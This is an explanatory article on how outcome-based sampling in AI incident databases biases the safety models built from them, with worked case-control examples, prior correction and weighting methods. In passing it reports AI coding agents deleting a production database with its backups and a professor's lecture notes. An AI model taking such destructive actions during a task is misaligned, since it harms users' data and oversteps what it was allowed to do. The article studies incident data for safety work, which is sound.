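# Outcome-based sampling bias in AI incident datasets used to train safety models

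## What does it mean that AI incident datasets are sampled by outcome?

An AI incident dataset is a collection of records of AI failures and harms. Some list news stories about chatbots that gave dangerous advice or robotaxis that hit cyclists. Others are companies' private logs of sessions in which a model misbehaved. Researchers use these datasets to study how AI systems fail, and developers use some of them to build safety models, which are software that estimates how risky a use of AI is or blocks it. The datasets are sampled by outcome, meaning that people add each record because harm occurred or nearly occurred. The alternative would be to draw sessions at random from all uses of AI and then check how each one turned out.

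Epidemiologists have long sampled by outcome. To learn what causes a rare cancer, they usually start with patients who already have it, find some people who don't, and compare the two groups' histories, rather than follow healthy people and wait for cases. They know fairly precisely what such a comparison can show and when it misleads. The same reasoning applies to AI incidents, but how well depends on how each dataset was collected.

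### How a record gets in

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers and human editors. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor recounts starting work on it in late 2018, using aviation's accident archives as the model. No law required anyone to report AI failures, so the first records came from the press. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant took key words from an existing list of links, searched Google for them, and read the promising results on the first three pages. The maintainers ask users to treat the collection as representative only of "public incidents".

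Today anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not rule on whether every allegation is true.

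The guide illustrates this selection with two robots. One moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which counts as a near harm and is included. The other detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, and such an episode is usually excluded because a built-in safeguard worked. The two robots may have behaved identically until they were stopped. An engineer who wanted to know how often such safeguards work would need records of both episodes, but the dataset would usually contain only the first.

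Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents, backed by over 3,000 reports, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By 19 September 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1697 and the highest report number was 7977. These serial numbers indicate the database's size only roughly, because editors merge duplicates. The pace of growth partly reflects what the editors happen to be reading. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes the 148 incident numbers added from May to July 2026, which include a conspicuous cluster from Kosovo. He had noticed manipulated election videos there and then searched back through the local press. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a place.

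The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) with far less human labour. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. A small language model discards the AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. About 1,000 AI-related events a day go through this filter. The methodology gives two different figures for how many are kept, around 10 a day and an average of 30. The OECD's *AIM* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entry dated from 10 November 2026, and about 19,565 when its newest dated from 2 December. That increase of about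 29 a day is closer to the second figure, although part of it could come from older events that the OECD is still reprocessing.

These entries can't all be counted as harms, because a hazard can be just a warning about AI. One entry for 2 December 2026 records that Elon Musk warned in interviews that AI might end humanity, and it was not prompted by anything a particular AI system did that day.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the news-based collections. It began with 683 million news records, mostly in English and Chinese. Keyword matching and other selection steps cut these to 5.35 million about AI. A language model picked out 777,100 reports of AI risk, of which 264,700 described a specific event, and other software grouped these into 54,386 incidents. Three in ten incidents rest on a single report, while the most heavily covered has 151. About two thirds of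 the event reports come from a licensed Chinese news feed that already consisted of negative AI stories, so they were selected by outcome twice, once in the feed and once in RiskNet's own filtering.

The last sort of dataset, mostly out of public view, consists of developers' logs of sessions that a user complained about or an automated monitor flagged. McGregor argues that firms avoid writing down anything they would have to call a harm, because plaintiffs could demand the document in court, but that many collect what he calls "incident analogues": complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws in a model. These logs may well be larger than the AI Incident Database. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays a September 2026 Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) at OpenAI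 and other companies, most of them not known to have caused harm in the real world. The logs' size matters less here than the fact that a developer can, at least in principle, also look up the sessions in which nothing went wrong, which nobody can do with a newspaper archive.

### What people build from the records

Many of the tools researchers have built from the public databases sort reports. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database to train models that match a new report to the incident it belongs to. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar matcher and fine-tuned a language model on 2,285 labelled incidents to assign risk levels from the EU's AI Act. The language model agreed with the reference label 54% of the time, and they used it to label the full collection.

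Other projects score the severity of incidents. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page describes a pipeline in which a language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared how eight language models and expert reviewers classified the reports. Even a perfect severity score would measure how bad an incident was once it had happened, not how likely it was to happen. MIT cautions that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

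Companies also use the records to anticipate risks. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, describe a system from the firm Trustible that takes a company's planned use of AI and retrieves past incidents with a similar purpose. They caution that finding no match is not evidence that a use is safe, because the database over-represents events that drew attention from the press or academics. A tester can also rebuild an incident as an evaluation scenario, giving a new model the same tools and instruction to see whether it repeats the mistake.

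None of these is a guardrail, a classifier that sits between a user and a model and blocks dangerous requests or replies. Published accounts suggest that deployed guardrails make little use of the public incident databases, partly because a guardrail has to classify prompts and actions, which news stories seldom reproduce. Meta trained its first Llama Guard model, released in December 2023, on roughly 14,000 labelled prompts and replies, with prompts from a collection in which people had tried to provoke an Anthropic model into harmful answers. Anthropic trained its "constitutional classifiers" of 2025 largely on conversations that language models had generated for that purpose. Developers mostly don't disclose how much data they add from their own flagged sessions.

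The worry about guardrails applies whenever harm, or the expectation of harm, determined which examples went into their training data, even if none came from the AI Incident Database. A team that keeps its successful attacks and drops the failed ones samples by outcome, just as a newspaper does. If it keeps the failed attacks too, it selects by the attacker's intent instead, but the data still contains far more harm than ordinary use does. In synthetic data, the share of harmful examples is whatever the maker requested.

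### Following everyone, or starting from the harm

A cohort study is the direct way to find out whether a property of a system leads to harm. It follows every use in a group and counts how many end badly with the property and without it. Epidemiologists call such a property an exposure. "Feature" is safer here, because AI researchers also use "exposure" for the amount of use, meaning the number of sessions, users or miles in which harm could have occurred. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use it that way in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, where they point out that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. A cohort study separates the last two because it also counts the uneventful sessions.

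A cohort study needs many records when harm is rare. If one session in a thousand causes harm, a random sample of 2,000 sessions will contain about two harmful ones, which is too few to learn much from. A case-control study instead collects cases, the records in which the harm occurred, and a separate set of controls, comparison records in which it did not. With 1,000 of each, a sample of 2,000 records provides far more information about what distinguishes harmful sessions from harmless ones.

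An example with invented numbers shows what the design gains and loses. Suppose people run 1,000,000 sessions with an AI agent, and in 200,000 of them the agent has write access to live data, meaning it can change or delete the originals rather than a copy. The harm in question is serious damage to a user's data or work. The AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026) covers a similar real incident, in which the coding agent Claude Code reportedly deleted the production database and backup snapshots of the website DataTalks.Club. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed another, in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, though he got them back.

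In the example, 600 of the 200,000 sessions with write access cause harm, a risk of 0.3%. Of the 800,000 sessions without it, 400 cause harm, a risk of 0.05%, so sessions with write access are six times as likely to cause harm. The base rate, the share of all sessions that cause harm, is 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%.

### What the cases cannot show by themselves

Someone who has only the 1,000 cases can see that 600 of them, or 60%, involved write access. In the notation of probability this is P(feature | harm), the chance of finding the feature given that harm occurred. A safety model needs the reverse, P(harm | feature), the chance of harm given the feature, which is 0.3%. The two differ by a factor of 200. Bayes' theorem connects them:

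P(harm | feature) = P(feature | harm) × P(harm) / P(feature)

With the example's numbers, 0.6 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.003. Only the 0.6 comes from the cases, because the 0.001 and the 0.2 describe the whole million sessions.

The error can affect the direction of the association as well as its size. With the same 1,000 cases, if 600,000 of the million sessions had write access, the risk would be 0.1% with or without it, so write access would not help predict incidents. If 900,000 had it, the risk would be about 0.07% with access and 0.4% without, so sessions with write access would have about one-sixth the risk. The incident dataset would be the same in both scenarios and in the original example. A finding that "60% of agent incidents involved write access" is therefore compatible with write access being dangerous, irrelevant or a sign of careful users.

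Let S = 1 if a session enters the dataset and S = 0 if it does not. A model trained only on sessions with S = 1 estimates P(harm | feature, S = 1), the probability of harm given a feature among the included sessions. If the dataset contains only harmful sessions, that probability is 100% for every feature. A classifier that labelled every session harmful would make no mistakes on such data, but it would be useless in deployment because it would also flag every harmless session.

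### What happens when controls come in

Now suppose the dataset includes all 1,000 harmful sessions and 1,000 controls drawn at random from the 999,000 harmless ones. About a fifth of the harmless sessions had write access, so the draw yields roughly 200 controls with access and 800 without.

| | All sessions | Harmful | True risk | Cases in sample | Controls in sample | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
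| Write access | 200,000 | 600 | 0.3% | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| No write access | 800,000 | 400 | 0.05% | 400 | 800 | 33% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The apparent risks are far too high, and the ratio between them is too low. 75% is only 2.25 times 33%, while the true ratio is 6. The sample does preserve the odds ratio, however. The odds of harm are the number of harmful sessions divided by the number of harmless ones. Among all sessions, the odds are 600 to 199,400 (about 0.003) with write access and 400 to 799,600 (about 0.0005) without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of just over 6. In the sample, the odds are 600 to 200 (3) with write access and 400 to 800 (0.5) without it, so the odds ratio is again 6.

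Every harmful session entered the sample, while a harmless one had a chance of about 1 in 999. Sampling therefore multiplied the odds of harm by about 999 in both rows of the table, and this factor cancels when one row's odds are divided by the other's to get the odds ratio. Because harm is so rare here, the odds ratio is also nearly identical to the ratio of the risks. The researcher can therefore use 2,000 sessions instead of a million to report that write access is associated with about six times the risk.

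The cancellation requires that, among harmful sessions, the chance of entering the sample does not depend on the feature, and that the same is true among harmless sessions. The chance may still differ between the two groups. The invented sample meets this requirement by assumption, but the real datasets may not.

The records in AI incident datasets also vary in how many harms they cover, whereas each case in the example is one session. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found 12 full matches for 2025. They estimated that those 12 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because a few records summarised whole populations of users while others concerned a single person. For 2024 they found two matches and two harms. Anyone comparing such records with sessions first has to decide what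 counts as one case.

### Three ways for the sample to mislead

Sampling by outcome most visibly distorts the share of harmful cases. Half the sample is harmful, compared with one in a thousand of all sessions, so a model trained on it will give an ordinary session with write access a 75% chance of ending in harm, which is 250 times too high. This estimate is also arbitrary, because it depends on how many controls the researcher drew. With 9,000 controls instead of 1,000, the apparent risk would have been 25% with write access and 5% without. If the true base rate is known, a short formula called prior correction can fix these estimates.

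The RiskNet report matcher is a mild real example, with pairs of reports instead of sessions. Zhang and colleagues trained it on data in which 25% of the pairs matched. Their test results imply that only about 4% of the pairs it then judged were true matches, and that about half of the pairs it accepted were wrong. The difference in shares probably doesn't fully explain the errors, since Zhang and colleagues also set a low threshold for accepting a match.

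The second distortion comes from the choice of controls. In the example, they are a random draw from all harmless sessions. The public databases contain no such sample, so anyone building a classifier has to get controls elsewhere. If they use logs of casual chat, where only 5% of sessions have write access, the 1,000 controls split into 50 and 950, and the odds ratio rises from 6 to 28.5. If they use logs from professional programmers, 60% of whom give the agent write access, the odds ratio falls to 1 and write access no longer appears to raise the risk. The cases are the same each time. The news articles that RiskNet's filters throw out can't serve as controls either, because a story about a product launch, for example, doesn't record a harmless session.

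Uneven detection is the third distortion, and the hardest to see from the data alone. A harm enters a dataset only if someone notices and reports it. People tend to notice quickly when an agent deletes a live database, but an agent without write access that puts a wrong figure in a report may do damage that nobody ever traces back to it. If 80% of the harms by agents with write access are recorded and 40% of those by agents without it, the dataset holds 480 cases with write access and 160 without. Even with perfectly random controls, the odds ratio is then 12, twice its true value. Neither adding more controls nor knowing the base rate would correct this. Mengesha and colleagues expect a similar bias in news-based databases, which they say favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm.

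## How can a model trained on too many incidents be corrected to the real rate of harm?

Prior correction subtracts the same constant from every log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the model predicts. The constant depends on the base rate, which has to come from outside the dataset. In the running example, the correction turns the apparent 75% risk with write access back into the true 0.3%.

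### Where the constant comes from

Let x stand for a session's features and, as before, let S = 1 if the session enters the dataset. Bayes' rule gives the odds of harm among the sampled sessions:

P(harm | x, S = 1) / P(no harm | x, S = 1) = [P(S = 1 | harm, x) / P(S = 1 | no harm, x)] × [P(harm | x) / P(no harm | x)]

If selection depends only on the outcome, x drops out of the first bracket, which is then the same number for every session. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

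sampled log-odds = true log-odds + ln [P(S = 1 | harm) / P(S = 1 | no harm)]

In the example, sampling multiplied the odds by about 999, so the constant added to the log-odds is ln 999, or about 6.9. Subtracting 6.9 from the log-odds is the same as dividing the odds by 999. The sample odds of 3 with write access become 0.003, and the sample odds of 0.5 without it become 0.0005, which correspond to the true risks of 0.3% and 0.05%.

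All of these corrections fail if selection also depends on the features, for instance because people notice some harms more readily than others or because the dataset's builder matched controls to cases on some feature.

Logistic regression suits this correction particularly well. It models the log-odds as an intercept plus a slope for each feature. In the balanced sample, the intercept is ln 0.5, about −0.7, and the slope for write access is ln 6, about 1.8. Among all million sessions, the intercept is −7.6 and the slope is still 1.8, because the constant changes only the intercept. Ross Prentice and Ronald Pyke published the general result in 1979. A researcher can fit an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data as if it were a random sample, and every estimate except the intercept will approach its true value as the sample grows (restated in Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Combining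 case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression*). *Regression for partially observed variables and nonparametric quantiles of conditional probabilities* (Pons, 2007) adds that logistic regression is the only parametric model that keeps its form under such sampling. Other models' probabilities can be corrected too, but changing the intercept is not enough.

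Political scientists have the same problem with wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, worked with 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. They argued that researchers could keep all the wars, draw a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, and correct the intercept afterwards:

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln [((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

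Here τ is the true base rate and ȳ is the share of cases in the sample. With τ at 0.1% and ȳ at 50%, the expression in square brackets is 999, as before. With 9,000 controls instead of 1,000, ȳ is 10% and the expression is 111. The sample odds with write access are now one third, and dividing them by 111 gives a risk of 0.3%, the same as before.

Because the correction accounts for the share of cases in the sample, the builder can choose the number of controls for precision alone. King and Zeng advise collecting every available case and rarely more than two to five times as many controls, because each additional control adds less information once controls outnumber cases.

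### How much a wrong base rate matters

The dataset offers no check on τ. Tang and colleagues show that a single case-control sample cannot identify the intercept or the true share of cases, however large it is. The 2,000 records in the example would look the same if harm occurred in one session in ten thousand or one in a hundred, as long as 60% of harmful sessions and 20% of harmless ones involved write access. The builder has to assume a base rate or estimate it from other data, and the corrected risks follow the assumption almost in proportion:

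| Assumed base rate | Risk with write access | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

The relative risk stays close to 6 in all three rows, so τ isn't needed to compare the two groups, but it is needed to state the risk of a session.

When the base rate τ is uncertain, the corrected risk should be reported as a range. King and Zeng point to a method from their other work in which the user says only that τ probably lies within some interval, or that it is completely unknown, and gets a set of possible answers. If an AI developer can say only that the base rate is between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred, the risk with write access would be between 0.03% and 2.9%. That range may still be enough to settle a decision, depending on the threshold for action.

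### Ranking and thresholds

The correction adds the same constant to every session's log-odds, so it doesn't change how the model ranks sessions by risk. A team that reviews the riskiest 100 sessions each day will pick the same 100 with or without it. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, also stays the same because it depends only on the ranking.

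The correction can change decisions that depend on a risk threshold. Suppose a developer can require human approval before an agent continues, and judges a missed harm to be 500 times as bad as an unnecessary request for approval. Approval is then worth requiring when the odds of harm exceed 1 to 500, a risk of about 0.2%. In the corrected model, only sessions with write access exceed that threshold. The uncorrected model estimates the risk at 75% with write access and 33% without it, so every session would need approval.

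The developer could instead leave the model alone and move the threshold. The 0.2% threshold corresponds to odds of about 1 to 500, and multiplying these by 999 gives odds of about 2 to 1, or a threshold of 67%. This separates the sessions scored at 75% from those scored at 33% just as well. A guardrail that only blocks or allows may therefore never need corrected probabilities, provided that someone sets its threshold on realistic traffic. But calculating the new threshold requires the same base rate as correcting the model. At an assumed base rate of 0.01%, neither group of sessions would reach the 0.2% threshold, and at 1% both would.

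The probabilities need to be corrected if anyone reads them as risks or adds them up. Without correction, they add up to about 417,000 harmful sessions over the million sessions, when only 1,000 occurred.

### Weighting the records instead

The alternative to shifting the intercept is to weight each record during training by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. Charles Manski and Steven Lerman proposed this in 1977 for studies that sampled people by the choices they had made. In King and Zeng's notation, each case gets the weight τ/ȳ and each control gets (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). In the example these are 0.002 and 1.998, so one control counts as much as 999 cases. Among sessions with write access, the 600 cases have a total weight of 1.2 and the 200 controls have a total weight of about 400, which gives a risk of 0.3%.

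The two methods agree here because the model has a separate parameter for each group and can fit both exactly. They disagree when the model has the wrong shape. Suppose that 150,000 of the 200,000 sessions with write access let the agent change one database, and 150 of those cause harm, while the other 50,000 let it change two databases and 450 cause harm. The odds of harm double from no database to one and then rise about ninefold from one to two. A logistic regression that treats the number of databases as a single quantity has to use the same factor for both steps. Fitting it both ways, with the correct base rate, gives:

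| Databases the agent can change | Sessions | Harmful | True risk | Prior correction | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 | 400 | 0.05% | 0.046% | 0.042% |
| One | 150,000 | 150 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| Two | 50,000 | 450 | 0.9% | 0.62% | 0.78% |

Neither fit is right, but prior correction does worse for the riskiest sessions. In the balanced sample, about 90% of the sessions with two databases are harmful, and the model predicts 86%. The fitting procedure penalizes this error only lightly, but it lowers the odds from 9 to about 6, and dividing by 999 leaves them too low by the same proportion. Weighting fits the model to something resembling the full million sessions, where the 450 harms in two-database sessions have more influence on the fit. Its predictions also add up to the 1,000 harms that occurred, while the prior-corrected predictions fall about 6% short even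 though τ is correct.

King and Zeng report that weighting uses the data somewhat less efficiently than prior correction when the model's form is right, though the loss is usually small. If one unusual kind of harmless session turns up three times among the 1,000 controls instead of once, the weighted fit counts the two extra appearances as about 2,000 sessions. Ordinary software also computes badly wrong standard errors for weighted data, so King and Zeng use "robust" ones instead. They recommend prior correction when the researcher is confident of the model's form, and weighting otherwise. Few builders of safety models can be confident of that, so weighting is probably the better default for a simple model with plenty of controls.

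These weights work in the opposite direction from the "class weights" that machine-learning practitioners often apply to rare outcomes, though the two are easy to confuse. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 review, lists a model whose developers gave people who had died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else 1/125. Such weights multiply the odds of suicide in the training data by 124, creating the distortion that prior correction removes.

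### When there are very few cases

King and Zeng's paper is also known for a second correction, which researchers sometimes mistake for the first. It corrects a bias that affects logistic regression when a sample contains few events, even if the sample is random. King and Zeng illustrate the bias with harmful and harmless observations spread along a line, with the harmful ones mostly to the right. Thousands of harmless observations are enough to locate the right end of their range, but five harmful ones will rarely include the leftmost that could occur. The model therefore places the boundary between the groups too far to the right and underestimates the chance of an event.

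For a simple model with one feature whose slope is known, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the error in the intercept:

bias ≈ (p − 0.5) / (n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of observations and p is the share of events. In a random sample of 5,000 sessions with five harmful ones, the bias is about −0.1, which makes the estimated risk roughly 10% too low. In a balanced sample, p is 0.5 and the formula gives a bias of zero. The small-sample correction would therefore change almost nothing in the running example, while the intercept shift divides the odds by 999. The intercept shift lowers the estimated risk of a rare harm, and the small-sample correction raises it.

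The small-sample correction matters more when events are rarer and models have more parameters. Even in simulations with 20,000 observations, 0.15% of them events, King and Zeng found an average difference of 53.5% between the relative risks from ordinary logistic regression and those from their preferred method. Their method also accounts for uncertainty in the estimated slopes, which raises very small probabilities a little further. Someone studying the dozen chatbot self-harm records that Mengesha and colleagues found for 2025 would have reason to use the method, whether or not they also corrected the base rate.

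### What happened when researchers rebalanced real data

Many machine-learning practitioners deliberately raise the share of positive records in their training data, because they believe that a model can't learn a rare outcome from data in which 99% of the records are negative. They throw away negative records (undersampling), duplicate positive ones (oversampling), or create new positives by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). Researchers can use this practice to test the theory by training one model on the original data and another on the rebalanced data, then testing both on records with the true share of positives.

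van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, ran this comparison for logistic regression in 24 simulated scenarios, with 2,000 runs of each. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. It did ruin the calibration. They measured this with the calibration intercept, the number one must add to a model's predicted log-odds to make its average prediction right. A negative value means that the model overestimates risk. When 1% of the records were events, the median intercept after rebalancing was −4.5 or lower, and Bayes' rule predicts −ln 99, or −4.6. When 10% were events it was −2.1 or lower, against a predicted −2.2.

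When van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated only the intercept, using the original data, the median calibration intercepts returned to near zero (between −0.07 and 0.03) in all but one scenario. In that scenario, undersampling had left about 25 events and 25 non-events to estimate 24 slopes.

They also tried rebalancing on records from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of them malignant. With the usual threshold of 50%, a model trained on the original data found only 31% of the cancers in the test set. Rebalancing raised this to around 70%, but lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect. Because the rebalanced models overstated the risk of cancer, using them to refer every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have done more harm through unnecessary referrals than good through necessary ones.

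*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients and to eight types of model, including neural networks and several methods based on decision trees. Rebalancing changed the AUC by an average of 0.01 or less and generally made calibration worse. For a neural network that predicted diabetes, where the true share of cases was 13.9%, undersampling produced a calibration intercept of −1.83, close to the −1.82 predicted by Bayes' rule.

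The theoretical correction is less accurate when the extra cases are duplicated or invented. When Andersen and colleagues used a tree-based model to predict deaths in intensive care, the theoretical intercept on one dataset was −3.0. Undersampling gave −3.2, but oversampling gave −0.9 and SMOTE gave −0.4. A flexible model can memorise repeated records, which probably explains much of the oversampling result, while SMOTE adds patients interpolated from real ones instead of sampling real patients. With either method, subtracting the theoretical constant would have made the model severely underestimate risk. This matters for guardrails because their developers often write or generate additional harmful prompts. A hundred paraphrases of one dangerous request don't meet the formula's assumption that the extra cases are real records drawn at random from all harmful uses.

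### Neural classifiers and unlabelled sessions

A neural classifier usually ends by computing a log-odds, called a logit, and converting it to a probability. King and Zeng show that prior correction works for these classifiers too, because only the constant term in the last layer has to change. *Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information* (Shi, Zheng and Yu, 2024) illustrates this with networks trained on 500 cases and 500 controls. The networks' average estimate had the same shape as the true curve but was too high by a constant.

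For a guardrail built on a language model, the logit may be the difference between the model's scores for the words "unsafe" and "safe". The developer can subtract the constant from that difference without retraining the model. The accuracy of the result is uncertain, because neither van den Goorbergh and colleagues nor Andersen and colleagues tested a language model, and their rarest outcomes occurred in 1% to 2% of records, at least ten times as often as harm in the running example.

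Unlike most epidemiologists, developers have a huge number of unlabelled sessions from actual use. Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker proposed in 2002 to estimate the unknown base rate from such data with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps until the estimate stops changing. It first corrects every prediction using the current guess for the base rate, then averages the corrected predictions to get the next guess. In the example, the guess starts at 50%, the base rate in the training data. The uncorrected predictions average 42% over the million sessions, so that becomes the new guess. The next round gives 35%, and the guess keeps falling.

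Shi and colleagues estimate the base rate without iterating. Their method needs only the average of some feature in the whole population and among the cases and controls:

base rate = (population average − control average) / (case average − control average)

They then use the result to weight the records. In the example, write access occurs in 20% of all sessions, 60% of harmful ones and 19.96% of harmless ones, and the formula gives exactly 0.1%. But this estimate depends on a difference of 0.04 percentage points between the population and the controls, which is too small to measure with a sample of 1,000 controls. If 199 of them have write access, the estimate is 0.25%. If 200 do, it is zero, and if 201 do, it is negative. When write access is the only feature, the EM algorithm relies on the same comparison and has the same weakness, except that its estimate can't fall below zero.

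A classifier that separated harmful from harmless sessions much more sharply would do better. But in the single-feature simulations that Shi and colleagues report, cases made up 19% to 35% of the population, far more than one in a thousand. For rare harms, having humans check a random sample of sessions would probably give a more reliable base rate than either method.

### Where a shift is not enough

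Prior correction shifts every log-odds by the same amount, so it can't fix log-odds that are too spread out or too close together. Neural networks are often overconfident, which makes their log-odds too spread out. Suppose a network trained on the balanced sample doubles every log-odds, so that it gives odds of 9 instead of 3 with write access, and 0.25 instead of 0.5 without it. Dividing by 999 then gives risks of 0.9% and 0.025%, when the true risks are 0.3% and 0.05%.

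Regularisation, which pulls a model's slopes towards zero to stop it from fitting noise, has the opposite effect. If it halved the slope for write access, the corrected risks would be about 0.17% and 0.07%. Such a pull can be hard to notice. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) examines a survey of Melbourne blood donors in which 77 of 4,799 samples tested positive for Covid antibodies. The estimated prevalence fell as the researchers added variables such as postcode and age. They traced much of the fall to weak assumptions about the slopes. Together, these assumptions pulled harder as the model grew, and they also distorted its estimate of the test's error rate. An incident model that did not estimate a test's error rate would not go wrong in quite the same way, but the fall happened in an analysis that a careful team had designed to measure prevalence.

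A developer can correct the spread of the model's log-odds without knowing the base rate, because outcome-based sampling doesn't change the slopes. The developer sets aside some cases and controls, checks whether the model's log-odds are too extreme on them, and divides all the log-odds by the number that gives the best fit. Machine-learning researchers call this temperature scaling. For the overconfident network the number is 2, which restores the odds of 3 and 0.5, and the shift then gives the right risks. The division has to come before the shift, because halving the log-odds afterwards would wrongly put the risk with write access at 8.7%.

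A more serious problem arises when the sessions themselves change after the dataset is complete. Prior correction, the EM algorithm and the formula from Shi and colleagues all assume label shift, which means that the base rate may differ between the training data and actual use, but the mix of features within harmful sessions and within harmless sessions stays the same. This is often reasonable for a disease, since a flu epidemic changes how many people are ill more than it changes the symptoms of flu. It is less reasonable for AI products, because changes to them can also alter the features of harmful and harmless sessions.

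Suppose the agent in the example becomes popular with programmers, and the share of sessions with write access rises from 20% to 50%. The risk within each group stays at 0.3% and 0.05%, but the overall base rate rises from 0.1% to 0.175%. A developer who measures the new rate and puts it into the formula will get 0.5% and 0.09%, both too high by three quarters, because the formula raises the estimate for every session when only the mix of sessions has changed. Keeping the old base rate would still give the right answers.

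If usage instead stays the same and the developer adds a confirmation step that halves the rate of harm with write access, to 0.15%, the base rate falls to 0.07%. Correcting the old model to that base rate gives 0.21% with write access and 0.035% without it. The corrected model therefore understates the safeguard's benefit and wrongly shows a lower risk for sessions the safeguard didn't affect. Leaving the base rate at 0.1% would be worse for sessions with write access, because their estimated risk would stay at 0.3%. The only remedy is to collect new cases and controls from after the change and estimate the slope again.

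## What should incidents be compared with?

Controls have to come from the sessions that could have produced the cases. Epidemiologists call these sessions the study base. A harmless session belongs to it only if it would have entered the dataset had it caused harm. In the running example, the study base is the million sessions with one agent. Casual chats and professional programmers' logs gave wrong odds ratios because neither was a random sample of the harmless sessions among that million.

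### What makes a fair control

*Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. I. Principles* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) is the classic account of how to choose controls, and *Modern sources of controls in case-control studies* (2025) still builds on it. Wacholder and colleagues ask that cases and controls come from the same study base, that other causes of harm not distort the comparison, and that researchers measure features equally well in both groups.

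A developer with complete logs can easily meet the first requirement by choosing controls at random from sessions with the same product, from the same months and in the same format as the cases. Any rule that excludes sessions has to apply to both groups, so a builder who drops very short sessions from the controls must also drop very short cases. *Deep clinical and biological phenotyping of the preterm birth*, the protocol of a study of newborns, warns against requiring controls to be healthy, since they only have to be free of the disease in question. Similarly, a session in which the agent was slow or got a date wrong is a valid control for a study of data loss.

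Controls are harder to choose for public incident databases, because nobody has a list of the sessions that the incidents come from. Wacholder and colleagues discuss a similar problem in studying male infertility. Infertile men become cases only if they try to have children and seek medical help, so the controls should be men who would also have sought help. For AI, the controls should be sessions that someone would have reported if they had gone wrong.

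Such controls would also correct for the uneven detection that doubled the odds ratio in the running example. If the reporting rates of 80% with write access and 40% without it also applied to the harmless sessions, a third of the controls would have write access instead of a fifth, and the odds ratio would return to 6. In practice, it is very hard to tell which harmless sessions qualify.

Incidents might be compared with other complaints that reached the developer through the same channel, such as complaints about billing, because the users who sent them have also shown that they report problems. Hospital studies often choose controls in a similar way, using patients whom the same hospital admitted for a different disease. This works if people with either disease would have gone to that hospital and if the feature being studied is unrelated to the control disease. Complaints about slow replies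 would therefore be a worse choice if write access makes the agent slower.

The second requirement is to account for confounders, which are other causes of harm that tend to accompany the feature. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) follows AI agents as a cohort and adjusts for the underlying language model and the task. It counts an agent's behaviour as a feature only if the behaviour came before the outcome.

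AI incident data most plainly violates the third requirement, equal accuracy. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note that reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out the agent's chain of thought and browser history. A developer's own logs may contain both. The public accounts also contain errors. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 incidents involving AI agents against the most detailed sources available and had to correct 76, usually a number, date or model name. Two conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, while the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

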